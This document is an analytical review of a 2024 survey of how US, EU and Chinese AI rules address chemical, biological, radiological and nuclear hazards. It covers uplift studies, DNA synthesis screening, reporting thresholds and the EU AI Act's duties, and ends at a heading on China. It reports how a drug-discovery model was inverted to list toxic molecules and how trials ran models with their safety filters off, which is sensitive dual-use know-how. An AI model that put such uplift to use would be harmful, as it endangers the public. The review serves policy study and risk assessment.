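# Elliot McKernon and Deric Cheng's review of how AI rules address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards

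## What is the review, and what does a reader need to know first?

*AI and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Hazards: A Regulatory Review* is a short survey of how the United States, the European Union and China dealt with AI that could contribute to mass-casualty harm. Elliot McKernon and Deric Cheng published it on 10 May 2024 for Convergence Analysis, a small non-profit research organisation. They found detailed directives in the United States, most of them orders to study the problem, and no specific binding rules in the EU or China. They judged these measures, taken together, "wholly insufficient". The review describes the law as it stood at publication. Eight months later, President Trump revoked the US executive order at the centre of the review.

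### The authors and the series

McKernon was a writer and researcher at Convergence who had a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Manchester and had worked as a science writer since 2020. Cheng led Convergence's governance research, and had previously studied computer science at Princeton and worked as an engineer at Google and the blockchain company Alchemy. These details come from their biographies in Cheng and McKernon (2024), *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape*, the full report that includes the review. Neither biography lists training in law, biology or weapons. Cheng has since become director of research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with how people share the economic gains from AI.

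McKernon and Cheng had outside help. They thank Melissa Hopkins for feedback on the review, and the full report's acknowledgements list Hopkins again, with Ben Harack and Sean McGregor, for comments on incident reporting and CBRN risks in particular. Hopkins is very probably the person whom Tech Policy Press lists as a health security policy advisor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and who has a law degree.

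Convergence Analysis grew out of a research collaboration that David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain began in 2017. In its launch announcement, it gave its mission as "designing a safe and flourishing future for humanity in a world with transformative AI". It both studies and advocates policies. According to its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, it had nine staff and a budget of $950,000 that year, from donors worried about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. A reader should therefore expect the review of AI rules to focus mostly on the worst cases, pandemics above all.

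The review belongs to a series that Convergence Analysis wrote as a primer for policymakers, researchers and anyone who wanted an overview of AI governance. Each post covered one topic, such as incident reporting or the cybersecurity of AI models, with some background, a summary of the American, European and Chinese rules, and a short analysis. Convergence chose those three governments because nearly all the leading AI laboratories fall under their jurisdiction. It warned readers that the full report would gradually go out of date.

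The CBRN post is labelled "last in a series of 10 posts", but McKernon's LessWrong page lists only nine topic posts, published between 11 March and 10 May 2024. The tenth may be the announcement of the full report, posted on 28 May. The review is the last of the full report's nine sections, on pages 67 to 74. Convergence says the report was its most-read publication of 2024, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, added it to its AI governance curriculum.

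The credit also varies. On LessWrong, a discussion site where much writing on AI risk appears, the review is credited to McKernon and Cheng. Convergence posted the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum, where McKernon's profile lists it under McKernon alone, although most other posts in the series name both. The full report credits both for everything in it, with Cheng first, so joint authorship is the sensible reading.

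### Four hazards and two roles for AI

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. McKernon and Cheng define the categories roughly as follows:

- Chemical hazards are toxic substances that can do serious harm to people or the environment, such as the nerve agent VX.
- Biological hazards are toxins and infectious agents that cause disease in humans, animals or plants, such as a virus able to start a pandemic.
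- Radiological hazards are materials that give off ionizing radiation, such as waste from nuclear power stations.
- Nuclear hazards involve fission or fusion and the enormous energy these can release, as in a nuclear weapon.

"Hazard" is wider than "weapon". A reactor accident counts, and so does a leak of an industrial chemical, whether or not anyone meant harm.

AI plays two different roles here. One is helping people cause harm. Discussions of this risk often mention the "barrier to entry", meaning the knowledge, skill, money and materials a person needs to make or use such a weapon. An AI model lowers this barrier if it explains a difficult procedure to someone who could not have worked it out, or proposes a molecule that a chemist would not have thought of. McKernon and Cheng worry about "malicious or naive actors", so their concern includes careless amateurs. They also expect AI to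 extend what capable, well-funded groups can do.

The other role is control, where a government or company puts an AI system in charge of something already dangerous, such as a nuclear power plant or part of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. This could cause harm even if nobody is malicious, because a system whose reasoning its operators do not understand may fail in a way they did not foresee. The review cites Dead Hand, a Soviet system of 1985, to show that militaries can be tempted by automation. Once activated, Dead Hand would automatically launch a nuclear strike on the United States if a command centre lost contact with the Kremlin and detected radiation in Moscow's atmosphere.

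The review's chemical and biological passages are about AI's role in helping people, and its radiological and nuclear passage is almost entirely about AI's role in control. McKernon and Cheng say very little about AI helping someone build a nuclear bomb. The only reader who commented on LessWrong was relieved by this, having expected to write "yet another comment" on how little human-level AI would help a nuclear weapons programme.

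The two risks also call for different remedies. If a government is worried that AI will help attackers, it can require developers to test their models, restrict who may use them, or guard the materials an attacker would need. The risk of AI being in control calls for rules for armed forces and plant operators. Most of the law in the review deals with AI helping attackers.

### Language models, design tools and mail-order DNA

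Two kinds of AI model matter for biology. A general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text, and anyone who can type a question can use it. Its breadth is worrying because it may put scattered expert knowledge within reach of people who lack the training to find or apply it. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as gene and protein sequences, and predicts how a molecule will behave or proposes a new one. Its user usually needs to know some biology already to set the task and use the answer.

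The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit that has also funded Convergence, makes much the same contrast in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*. It describes specialised systems as aids to designing new pathogens on a computer and finding virulence factors, the features that make a microbe harmful. It describes language models as a way for many more people to reach hazardous information.

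McKernon and Cheng argue that language models and biological design tools make each other more dangerous. Design tools increase the harm that one person can do, and language models increase the number of people able to use such tools. The review does not always separate the two, since it counts laboratory assistants built on language models as biological design tools. The distinction is useful because a rule for one can easily fail to cover the other. For instance, a design tool may take far less computation to train than a large language model, so a rule that covers only the largest training runs would not apply to it.

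Neither sort of model produces anything physical. To get physical DNA, biologists often order it from a commercial provider. DNA is a chain of four chemical units, written as the letters A, C, G and T, so a customer can send a gene's sequence as a text file. The provider builds the strand chemically and mails it to the customer. Biologists routinely buy DNA this way, as well as RNA, a related molecule. McKernon and Cheng call this purchase "a crucial step" between a theoretical pandemic design and an infectious reality, though turning a strand of DNA into a virus takes further laboratory work.

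Synthesis screening happens after a customer orders genetic material and before the provider makes it. The provider compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a plausible reason to want the material. If there is a match, the provider should ask questions and, if the case is suspicious, report it to the authorities. It need not refuse the order, because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses.

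Screening is appealing as an AI safeguard because it works the same way whether a customer got the design from a language model, a design tool or a textbook. But customers can avoid it with a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA or RNA in their own laboratory. Providers then have no order to inspect, so any check has to happen when the machine is sold or be built into the machine.

### How much force each kind of rule has

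The review compares documents that differ a good deal in legal force, and its verdict turns partly on that difference.

A US executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and Convergence Analysis' *Reviewing the Structure of Current AI Regulations* attributes the Biden administration's reliance on orders largely to gridlock in Congress. However, an order cannot allot new money, and it can apply to private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. Cheng and McKernon also warned in the full report that even binding orders might not last, because the next president can cancel them. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI and the main American document in the review, was in force until January 2025. Most of it directed agencies to write plans, studies and standards, and a few provisions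 applied directly to companies.

A condition on research funding works like a term in a contract. An agency that funds biology research can require its grantees to buy DNA only from providers that screen orders, and Executive Order 14110 required agencies to do this. A laboratory that ignores the condition puts its grant at risk. The condition doesn't apply to a private company that takes no federal money. It also doesn't require any provider to screen, though one that refuses will lose its publicly funded customers.

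An EU regulation is much stronger because it applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws, and regulators can punish those who break it. For the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, Convergence Analysis reports fines of between 1.5% and 7% of a firm's worldwide sales. Only the Act's numbered articles and annexes create duties. The recitals, which come before the articles, explain the lawmakers' reasons, and courts and regulators use them to interpret unclear articles. The passage on CBRN risks that McKernon and Cheng quote from the AI Act is a recital, although they label it an article.

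Chinese administrative measures are binding, though they rank below laws passed by the national legislature. Government bodies issue them, and for AI the issuer is usually the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The review relies on three sets of measures, covering recommendation algorithms (2021), "deep synthesis" or AI-generated media (2022) and generative AI (2023). McKernon had summarised them two months earlier, working from translations, in *A brief review of China's AI industry and regulations* (2024). The generative AI measures are binding even though their title calls them "interim". Where older laws set no penalty for a violation, officials can issue warnings, publish criticism, order corrections and, as a last step, suspend a service. These measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not internal use by companies or research institutes.

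These measures are worded broadly, which gives the regulator wide discretion over when to act. Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the generative AI measures offer the Chinese public little protection and do more to enable the industry. Later rules carry heavier penalties. The University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI* describes Chinese measures, in force since 15 July 2026, with fines of 10,000 to 200,000 yuan as well as suspension.

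### The argument in outline

McKernon and Cheng begin with the hazards. In chemistry, they argue, a model trained to recognise toxic molecules so that drug designers can avoid them can equally be used to search for them, and they cite an experiment in which researchers did this. In biology, they describe how language models, design tools and the trade in made-to-order DNA could together lead to a pandemic, though they grant that such misuse was unlikely with the language models of early 2024. Their nuclear concern is the loss of human control.

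The review then surveys the law, covering the US in much more detail than China or the EU. It goes through Executive Order 14110 provision by provision. China and the EU get one sentence each, the first noting that China's three main AI regulations contain nothing specific on CBRN hazards and the second including the quotation from the recital.

From this they draw four headline conclusions:

1. Reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI-enabled CBRN hazards should be a top global priority. They call these hazards arguably AI's "shortest and most immediate path" to catastrophic harm, and think it plausible that AI and under-regulated DNA synthesis will together lead to the release of an unprecedented pathogen within a decade.
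2. Present and near-future regulation is "wholly insufficient given the scale of potential risks". This is a relative judgement, so it depends on how large the danger is as well as on what the law requires. They want binding rules in place of studies, including mandatory safety and security requirements for the most capable models.
3. Good regulation will need AI experts, specialists in the hazards and policymakers to work closely together. Without both kinds of expert, they write, useful tests of a model's dangerous abilities are "difficult to impossible" to develop.
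4. The governance of AI in cybersecurity and the military matters for CBRN risk too. Attackers could turn AI hacking tools on weapons stockpiles, power plants or high-security laboratories, and armed forces that adopt AI widely may let it into the chain of command for their most destructive weapons.

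## Does the evidence support the review's account of the danger?

### Forty thousand molecules

The chemical part of Convergence Analysis's review rests on one experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to search for new drugs. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) recounts that the company prepared a conference talk in 2021 on how such software might be misused. Its program, MegaSyn, normally proposes possible medicines and avoids toxic ones. For the talk, the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. It listed 40,000 candidates in under six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The list included some known chemical weapons and many new molecules.

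McKernon and Cheng got two details of this wrong. They credit the work to the Swiss Federal Institute for Nuclear, Biological, and Chemical Protection (Spiez Laboratory). But four people wrote *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), and only one of them worked for the Swiss laboratory and contributed in a personal capacity. Two others worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and one for King's College London. The mix-up probably arose because the talk was for the laboratory's conference.

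They also write that "the same model" produced the list, just after describing a study in which a model learned from about 2,500 molecules to predict which chemicals would work as antibiotics. That was a different system, which judged molecules that researchers gave it, whereas MegaSyn proposes new ones. This error matters more than the first because it implies that any drug-discovery model would design poisons on request. A model that has learned only about antibiotic activity has no measure of toxicity that someone could reverse to favor toxic molecules.

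Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would also take much more work. The toxicity scores are predictions, and some of the new molecules may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. An attacker would have to find a way to make one, obtain the ingredients, produce enough without being poisoned, and then deliver it. The known weapons on the list are good evidence that the search works, since the training data did not include them, but an attacker gains little from rediscovering weapons that governments have known about for decades.

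Professionals ran the experiment with their own software, so it shows that people who already have such software can misuse it cheaply and quickly, but not that AI lowers the barrier for non-experts.

### The two studies of early 2024

On biology, McKernon and Cheng cite studies by OpenAI and by RAND, an American research organisation. They summarise both as finding that language models were "not more prone to misuse than standard internet searches" for biological and chemical weapons. Both studies covered only biological weapons, and OpenAI's finding was less reassuring than this summary.

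*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the RAND exercise, which used models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three played malicious groups planning an attack, with three teams assigned to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two had the internet plus one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

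A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its marks for biology and operations (the square root of their product), so strong logistics could not make up for hopeless biology. One team got 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its overall score was √(4.50 × 1.25), or about 2.37.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Results from three extra teams, all with a model, suggested that the people matter more than the model. Two of these teams knew little about biology or AI, and they came last and third from last of the 15. The third knew language models very well and got the best score, though fewer experts marked its plan. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of published research.

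OpenAI ran a larger, shorter study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. With GPT-4, accuracy scores were higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the other group, and completeness scores were higher by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

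### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no uplift"

RAND's comparison had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as big as the one RAND found about 64% of the time. So the result is no reason to think that the models mattered, though with only twelve teams it's weak evidence that they didn't. At the usual 95% level, the scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, which would be substantial when the average is around 3.5.

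OpenAI had a similar problem, since with 100 people it could detect only very large effects. It also tested many differences at once, which makes it more likely that one will look impressive by luck, so it set a stricter threshold for each, and none passed. If OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, the gain would have been statistically significant, as it acknowledges in a footnote. It also argues that the usual statistical tests are poorly suited to an early warning system, because they are designed to avoid false alarms, and a missed danger can do much more harm than a false alarm.

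Two months before the review came out, Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the two studies as conclusive. Although McKernon and Cheng argue that the risk is urgent, they understate it by saying there is no difference, when the studies only failed to detect much of one.

McKernon and Cheng also recommend the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, as a way to measure how far language models lower the barrier for CBRN hazards. The test consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with no radiological or nuclear section. It is called a proxy because the questions cover knowledge that is related to dangerous work but isn't dangerous itself. A high score means that a model knows things a weapon-maker would find useful. It doesn't measure how far the model lowers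 the barrier, because no person uses the model and there is no comparison with an internet search.

### "Still unlikely" or "demonstrably already capable"?

The review seems to contradict itself. McKernon and Cheng write in the biology section that the risks are "still unlikely with today's cutting-edge LLMs", but in their conclusions they write that AI is "demonstrably already capable" of lowering the barrier to making biological and chemical weapons.

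The two sentences might be consistent if the first is about language models and the second about specialised tools. That reading partly works for chemistry, where MegaSyn did demonstrate something, though only in expert hands, but it doesn't work for biology. Even a year later, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), commissioned under President Biden's executive order, noted "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of AI biological tools. According to its summary figure, these tools had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. If there was so little evidence in 2025, nobody had demonstrated the danger in May 2024.

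McKernon and Cheng may have meant that a barrier can come down a little and still be high enough to make misuse unlikely. That reading is coherent, but "demonstrably" would still be too strong, since they report that the only two experiments they cite on the biological barrier found no difference. They could fairly have written "may already be capable" instead.

### What later experiments found

Much more evidence has appeared since then, and it supports different conclusions depending on whether people work at a computer or in a laboratory.

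Language models greatly improve novices' performance on biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four sets with an expert baseline, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them.

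The effect was much smaller in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks with harmless materials that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory but no teacher. Half could use the leading language models of the time, with the safety filters off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

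Here too, the finding of "no significant difference" leaves some uncertainty. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% and 19% in the two groups, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 steps. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

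The models may have helped so little because they often gave wrong advice, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found when they examined the participants' conversations for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so if bad advice caused the failures, the trial is already out of date. The more popular explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. In that case, a better chatbot may not help them much.

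Some biosecurity researchers think that attackers' lack of laboratory skill was never much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial supports this view only in part. Novices were better than expected at keeping cells alive, and more than half managed it even without AI. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, and participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, buy materials or avoid attention.

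Specialised tools have also advanced. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the first case of AI designing an entire viral genome, for a virus that infects bacteria, not people. It also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. This evidence supports McKernon and Cheng's concern about design tools better than anything they could cite in 2024.

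### Safeguards without proof

In 2025, three leading developers added safeguards against biological misuse, such as filters on what users ask and what models answer. Bengio and colleagues give their reasons:

- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as "high capability" in this area as a precaution, while saying it lacked definitive evidence.
- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached its danger threshold. Its own small trials had found a notable benefit to novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon.
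- Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

The companies made these decisions because they could not rule out that AI can help novices build weapons. The decisions don't prove that it can, but they do show that by 2025 the developers themselves no longer considered "still unlikely" a safe assumption.

The baseline for such tests is also changing. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's new model or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese one. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with an existing one can show how much risk its release adds, but not how much AI as a whole has added, and that total could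 become large through a series of small increases that each look acceptable.

### What remains unmeasured

No public study has measured whether AI helps someone carry out a complete biological or chemical attack, and it's hard to see how one could. Researchers who tried might break national law or the treaties banning these weapons, and publishing the results could help attackers. Studies instead use harmless substitute tasks and test one stage at a time. Governments may know more, particularly about other states' programmes, but much of that information is secret. Bengio and colleagues note that chemical risks have also had less attention than biological ones. Larger trials across all four hazards are at least feasible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a trial that invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable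 teams of non-specialists.

It's also unclear who gains most. Public debate is mostly about novices, but people with some university biology may benefit more because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). In OpenAI's 2024 test, biologists gained more than students, but only the biologists had the version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse. Reports of real misuse don't settle the question either. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes five cases of worrying biological research with Anthropic's models, which the company reported in September 2026. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

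Uplift trials also don't measure how many people want to carry out a biological attack. Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. McKernon and Cheng forecast that an unprecedented pathogen could plausibly escape or be released within a decade, but this depends on judgements about intent, accidents and luck that no experiment has tested. The low number of past attacks is only limited reassurance, because a single successful one could be catastrophic.

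### AI in charge of nuclear systems

The review supports its warning about AI in control of nuclear weapons and power plants with argument but no experimental evidence. McKernon and Cheng think it "quite likely" that using poorly understood AI in these systems would lead to dangerous failures. They report that many researchers want to keep such AI out of launch decisions and even out of the storage and maintenance of weapons, and they mention reports of US-Chinese talks about limits.

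The premise that AI is poorly understood and unreliable is well supported. Bengio and colleagues found that developers often can't explain their models' behaviour, and that no combination of methods yet makes AI reliable enough for critical uses. But the danger depends on what the AI is allowed to do. A ban on AI "anywhere near" nuclear technology would treat software that alerts an engineer to a possibly worn pump the same as software that can shut down a nuclear plant's cooling, though the second is far more dangerous.

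Dead Hand, the review's main example, shows the temptation to automate, but it followed a simple rule and involved no poorly understood AI. The danger was that a false alarm could trigger the rule with too little human judgement to stop it, and even a perfectly transparent program would have that flaw.

### Does it depend on the risk of extinction?

The LessWrong reader who found these nuclear dangers more realistic than AI-assisted bomb-making also questioned how much priority CBRN harms deserve. The reader argued that this depends on one's "p(doom)", the probability one gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. If it's zero, preventing chemical attacks is plainly good. But if it's 90%, the reader suggested, making today's weaker AI run smoothly could be counterproductive, because smaller problems might make people stop and reconsider before the larger disaster.

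The pothole argument challenges the review's first conclusion, that reducing these risks should be a top global priority, but not its facts. The reader didn't fully accept the argument, and preferred the direct benefit of fewer people being able to make chemical weapons to a speculative plan in which attacks provoke a backlash that saves humanity. That preference seems right, because the plan works only if a disaster would make governments more careful about advanced AI, and they might just as easily race to build it for defence. The argument also assumes that CBRN harms are small compared with extinction, but McKernon and Cheng most fear a pandemic worse than any in history.

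## What did the rules of May 2024 require, and what did the authors find missing?

### What the American order told agencies to do

McKernon and Cheng list ten provisions of Executive Order 14110 that relate to CBRN hazards. Their list mostly matches the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), but some of its omissions are important.

Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and is useful in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's first example of such a task is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons. A model that meets the definition still does so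 if its developer adds safeguards. The definition doesn't require developers to do anything, but section 4.2 relies on it.

Most of the other provisions gave work to federal agencies:

- Under section 4.1(b), the Energy Department had 270 days, until late July 2024, to plan tools for testing whether AI outputs could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats. It also had to develop guardrails against them. It had to carry out the plan only as far as the law and its budget allowed, a limit that McKernon and Cheng leave out.
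- Under section 4.4(a)(i), the Department of Homeland Security had to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, and recommend to the president how to regulate the models concerned.
- Under section 4.4(a)(ii), the Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which became their 2025 report. It was to cover the risks of training AI on the government's own pathogen data.
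- Section 4.4(b) dealt with synthesis screening. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had to write a framework for it, the Commerce Department had to develop technical standards with the industry, and Homeland Security had to stress-test the results. Agencies that fund biology research had to make screening a condition of their grants.

McKernon and Cheng introduce their list with the words "in full", but it omits section 4.7, which required agencies to review the security risks of releasing federal data that could help someone develop CBRN weapons, including by training an AI model on it. The omission is unfortunate because biological design tools depend on such data.

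### Which companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) went furthest because it applied to private companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or intended to develop them.

McKernon and Cheng mention only one part of this duty, reporting the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model produce harm) related to biological weapons. Companies also had to report their training plans, who held their models' weights, and how they protected those weights from theft. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so a thief could use them to run it without the developer's filters.

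Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report only the results of relevant tests they had already run. That guidance was not due until late July 2024, so when the review came out, a company that had run no tests had no results to report. This interim rule named biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones.

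The order left the Commerce Department to define which models the duty covered. Until the department did so, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower.

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model on DNA and protein sequences. That is twice the biological threshold, so the company must report. If it were training a general chatbot instead, it would have to report only if it used more than 500 times as much computation.

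The review gives only the lower threshold, so readers can't see how differently the order treated the two kinds of model. It also writes "at least" 10²³ where the order has "greater than", which makes no practical difference. Some copies of the review drop the superscript and print the threshold as "1023", which is a worse error because an ordinary laptop performs that many operations in about a millionth of a second.

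Even the lower threshold missed many design tools. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein shapes, took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 270 times below the threshold, and cost roughly $10,000.

Red-teaming also works poorly for biological design tools, according to *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Testers can ask a chatbot for existing knowledge about weapons, but they might have to make a new virus to find out whether a design tool can produce a virulent one.

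### The screening framework of April 2024

The White House published OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024, eleven days before the review. McKernon and Cheng include it in a list of further reading but don't explain what it did. The framework "recommends" that suppliers of DNA and RNA screen their orders. It placed its requirement on buyers with federal money, through the conditions of their grants.

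To sell to these customers, a supplier had to sign a statement called an attestation. In a draft form from the CDC, the US public health agency, suppliers attest that they screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders to the FBI or the Commerce Department, keep records for at least three years and protect their data against hackers. Suppliers had to update the attestation every year and give notice within 72 hours if they stopped following these practices.

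At first, a sequence of concern meant one whose closest match was a pathogen or toxin that US law already regulated. Suppliers had to check only orders of at least 200 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA or RNA). From 13 October 2026, they were to check stretches of 50 nucleotides and look for customers who split a dangerous sequence across several orders, according to the Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

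A 2006 *Guardian* investigation shows why the length matters. A reporter used an invented company name to order a 78-letter piece of smallpox DNA, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The framework's first standard would not have covered an order that short, but the second would have.

Makers of benchtop synthesizers had to check their buyers from the start, but they had until October 2026 to build sequence screening into the machines, according to the Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. Until then, an approved buyer could print a sequence of concern without an automatic check.

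Because the requirement was a condition of federal funding, privately funded laboratories and the suppliers that served only them could ignore it. Suppliers that attested to screening chose their own software and decided when to refuse an order. Agencies relied on the suppliers' word, and OSTP was still considering independent audits. It was unclear whether a federally funded laboratory could use private money to buy from a supplier that didn't screen, though the Center for Health Security advised against it.

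### Were the American rules "largely non-binding and exploratory"?

"Exploratory" fairly describes most of the order. Of the ten provisions McKernon and Cheng list, seven are definitions, studies, standards or other work for agencies, two make up the reporting duty, and one is the funding condition.

"Non-binding" is less accurate. Companies would have had to file the reports, because the order directed the Commerce Department to require them under an existing law. The funding condition would also bind researchers through the terms of their grants. For instance, the Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) directed officials to include the condition in new biology awards. Recipients had to buy DNA, RNA and synthesizers only from companies that attested to following the framework, and had to impose the same term on anyone they passed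 the money to.

However, that instruction came in November 2024. When the review appeared in May, the condition was a firm plan but didn't yet bind any laboratory, and agencies still had more than five months to write their conditions. OSTP later gave researchers a grace period until April 2025, but President Trump had revoked the order by then.

McKernon and Cheng could have made the stronger criticism that the order mainly required AI companies to provide information. Under section 4.2, a company could report that its model gave valuable help with biological weapons and still release the model. The company had to describe its security measures, but the section set no minimum standard for them. McKernon and Cheng's call for mandatory safety and security requirements identifies a real gap, though "non-binding" is the wrong word for it.

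### The European recital and the duties behind it

On the EU, McKernon and Cheng quote a passage from what they call "article (60m)" of the AI Act. The passage is a recital, so it creates no duty. It was numbered 60m in an earlier draft and is now recital 110. The final wording, in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, is slightly different. It mentions the need to "pay attention" to CBRN risks, where the review has "devote attention".

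McKernon and Cheng are right that the EU AI Act has no article specifically about CBRN hazards, but its general duties seem to cover them. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test those models, including adversarially, and to "assess and mitigate" the risks. The Act defines systemic risk to include foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety or public security. A chatbot that could help someone start an epidemic fits that definition well, and recital 110 confirms that lawmakers had such cases in mind.

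These duties go further than the American ones, since developers must reduce the risk as well as report it. They also start at a lower level of computation for general models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that the law firm Taylor Wessing sets out in *Obligations on GPAI providers*, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. But the Act has no lower threshold for biological models, and many design tools are probably too specialised to count as general-purpose at all. The two laws therefore catch different models:

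| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Must the developer report under the US order? | Does the EU presume systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | At most 3.7 × 10²⁰ | No | No |
| Large biological sequence model | 2 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| General chatbot | 2 × 10²³ | No | No |
| General chatbot | 5 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| General chatbot | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The review's claim that the EU "currently" had no specific binding requirements is partly defensible because of when it was published. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved the AI Act eleven days later, on 21 May 2024, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2024). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the date when the duties on general-purpose models took effect. But McKernon and Cheng also called "near-future"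 regulation insufficient, so they should have discussed Article 55. They could still have argued that it was too vague, since it names no CBRN test and doesn't define how much mitigation is enough.

### China's three regulations

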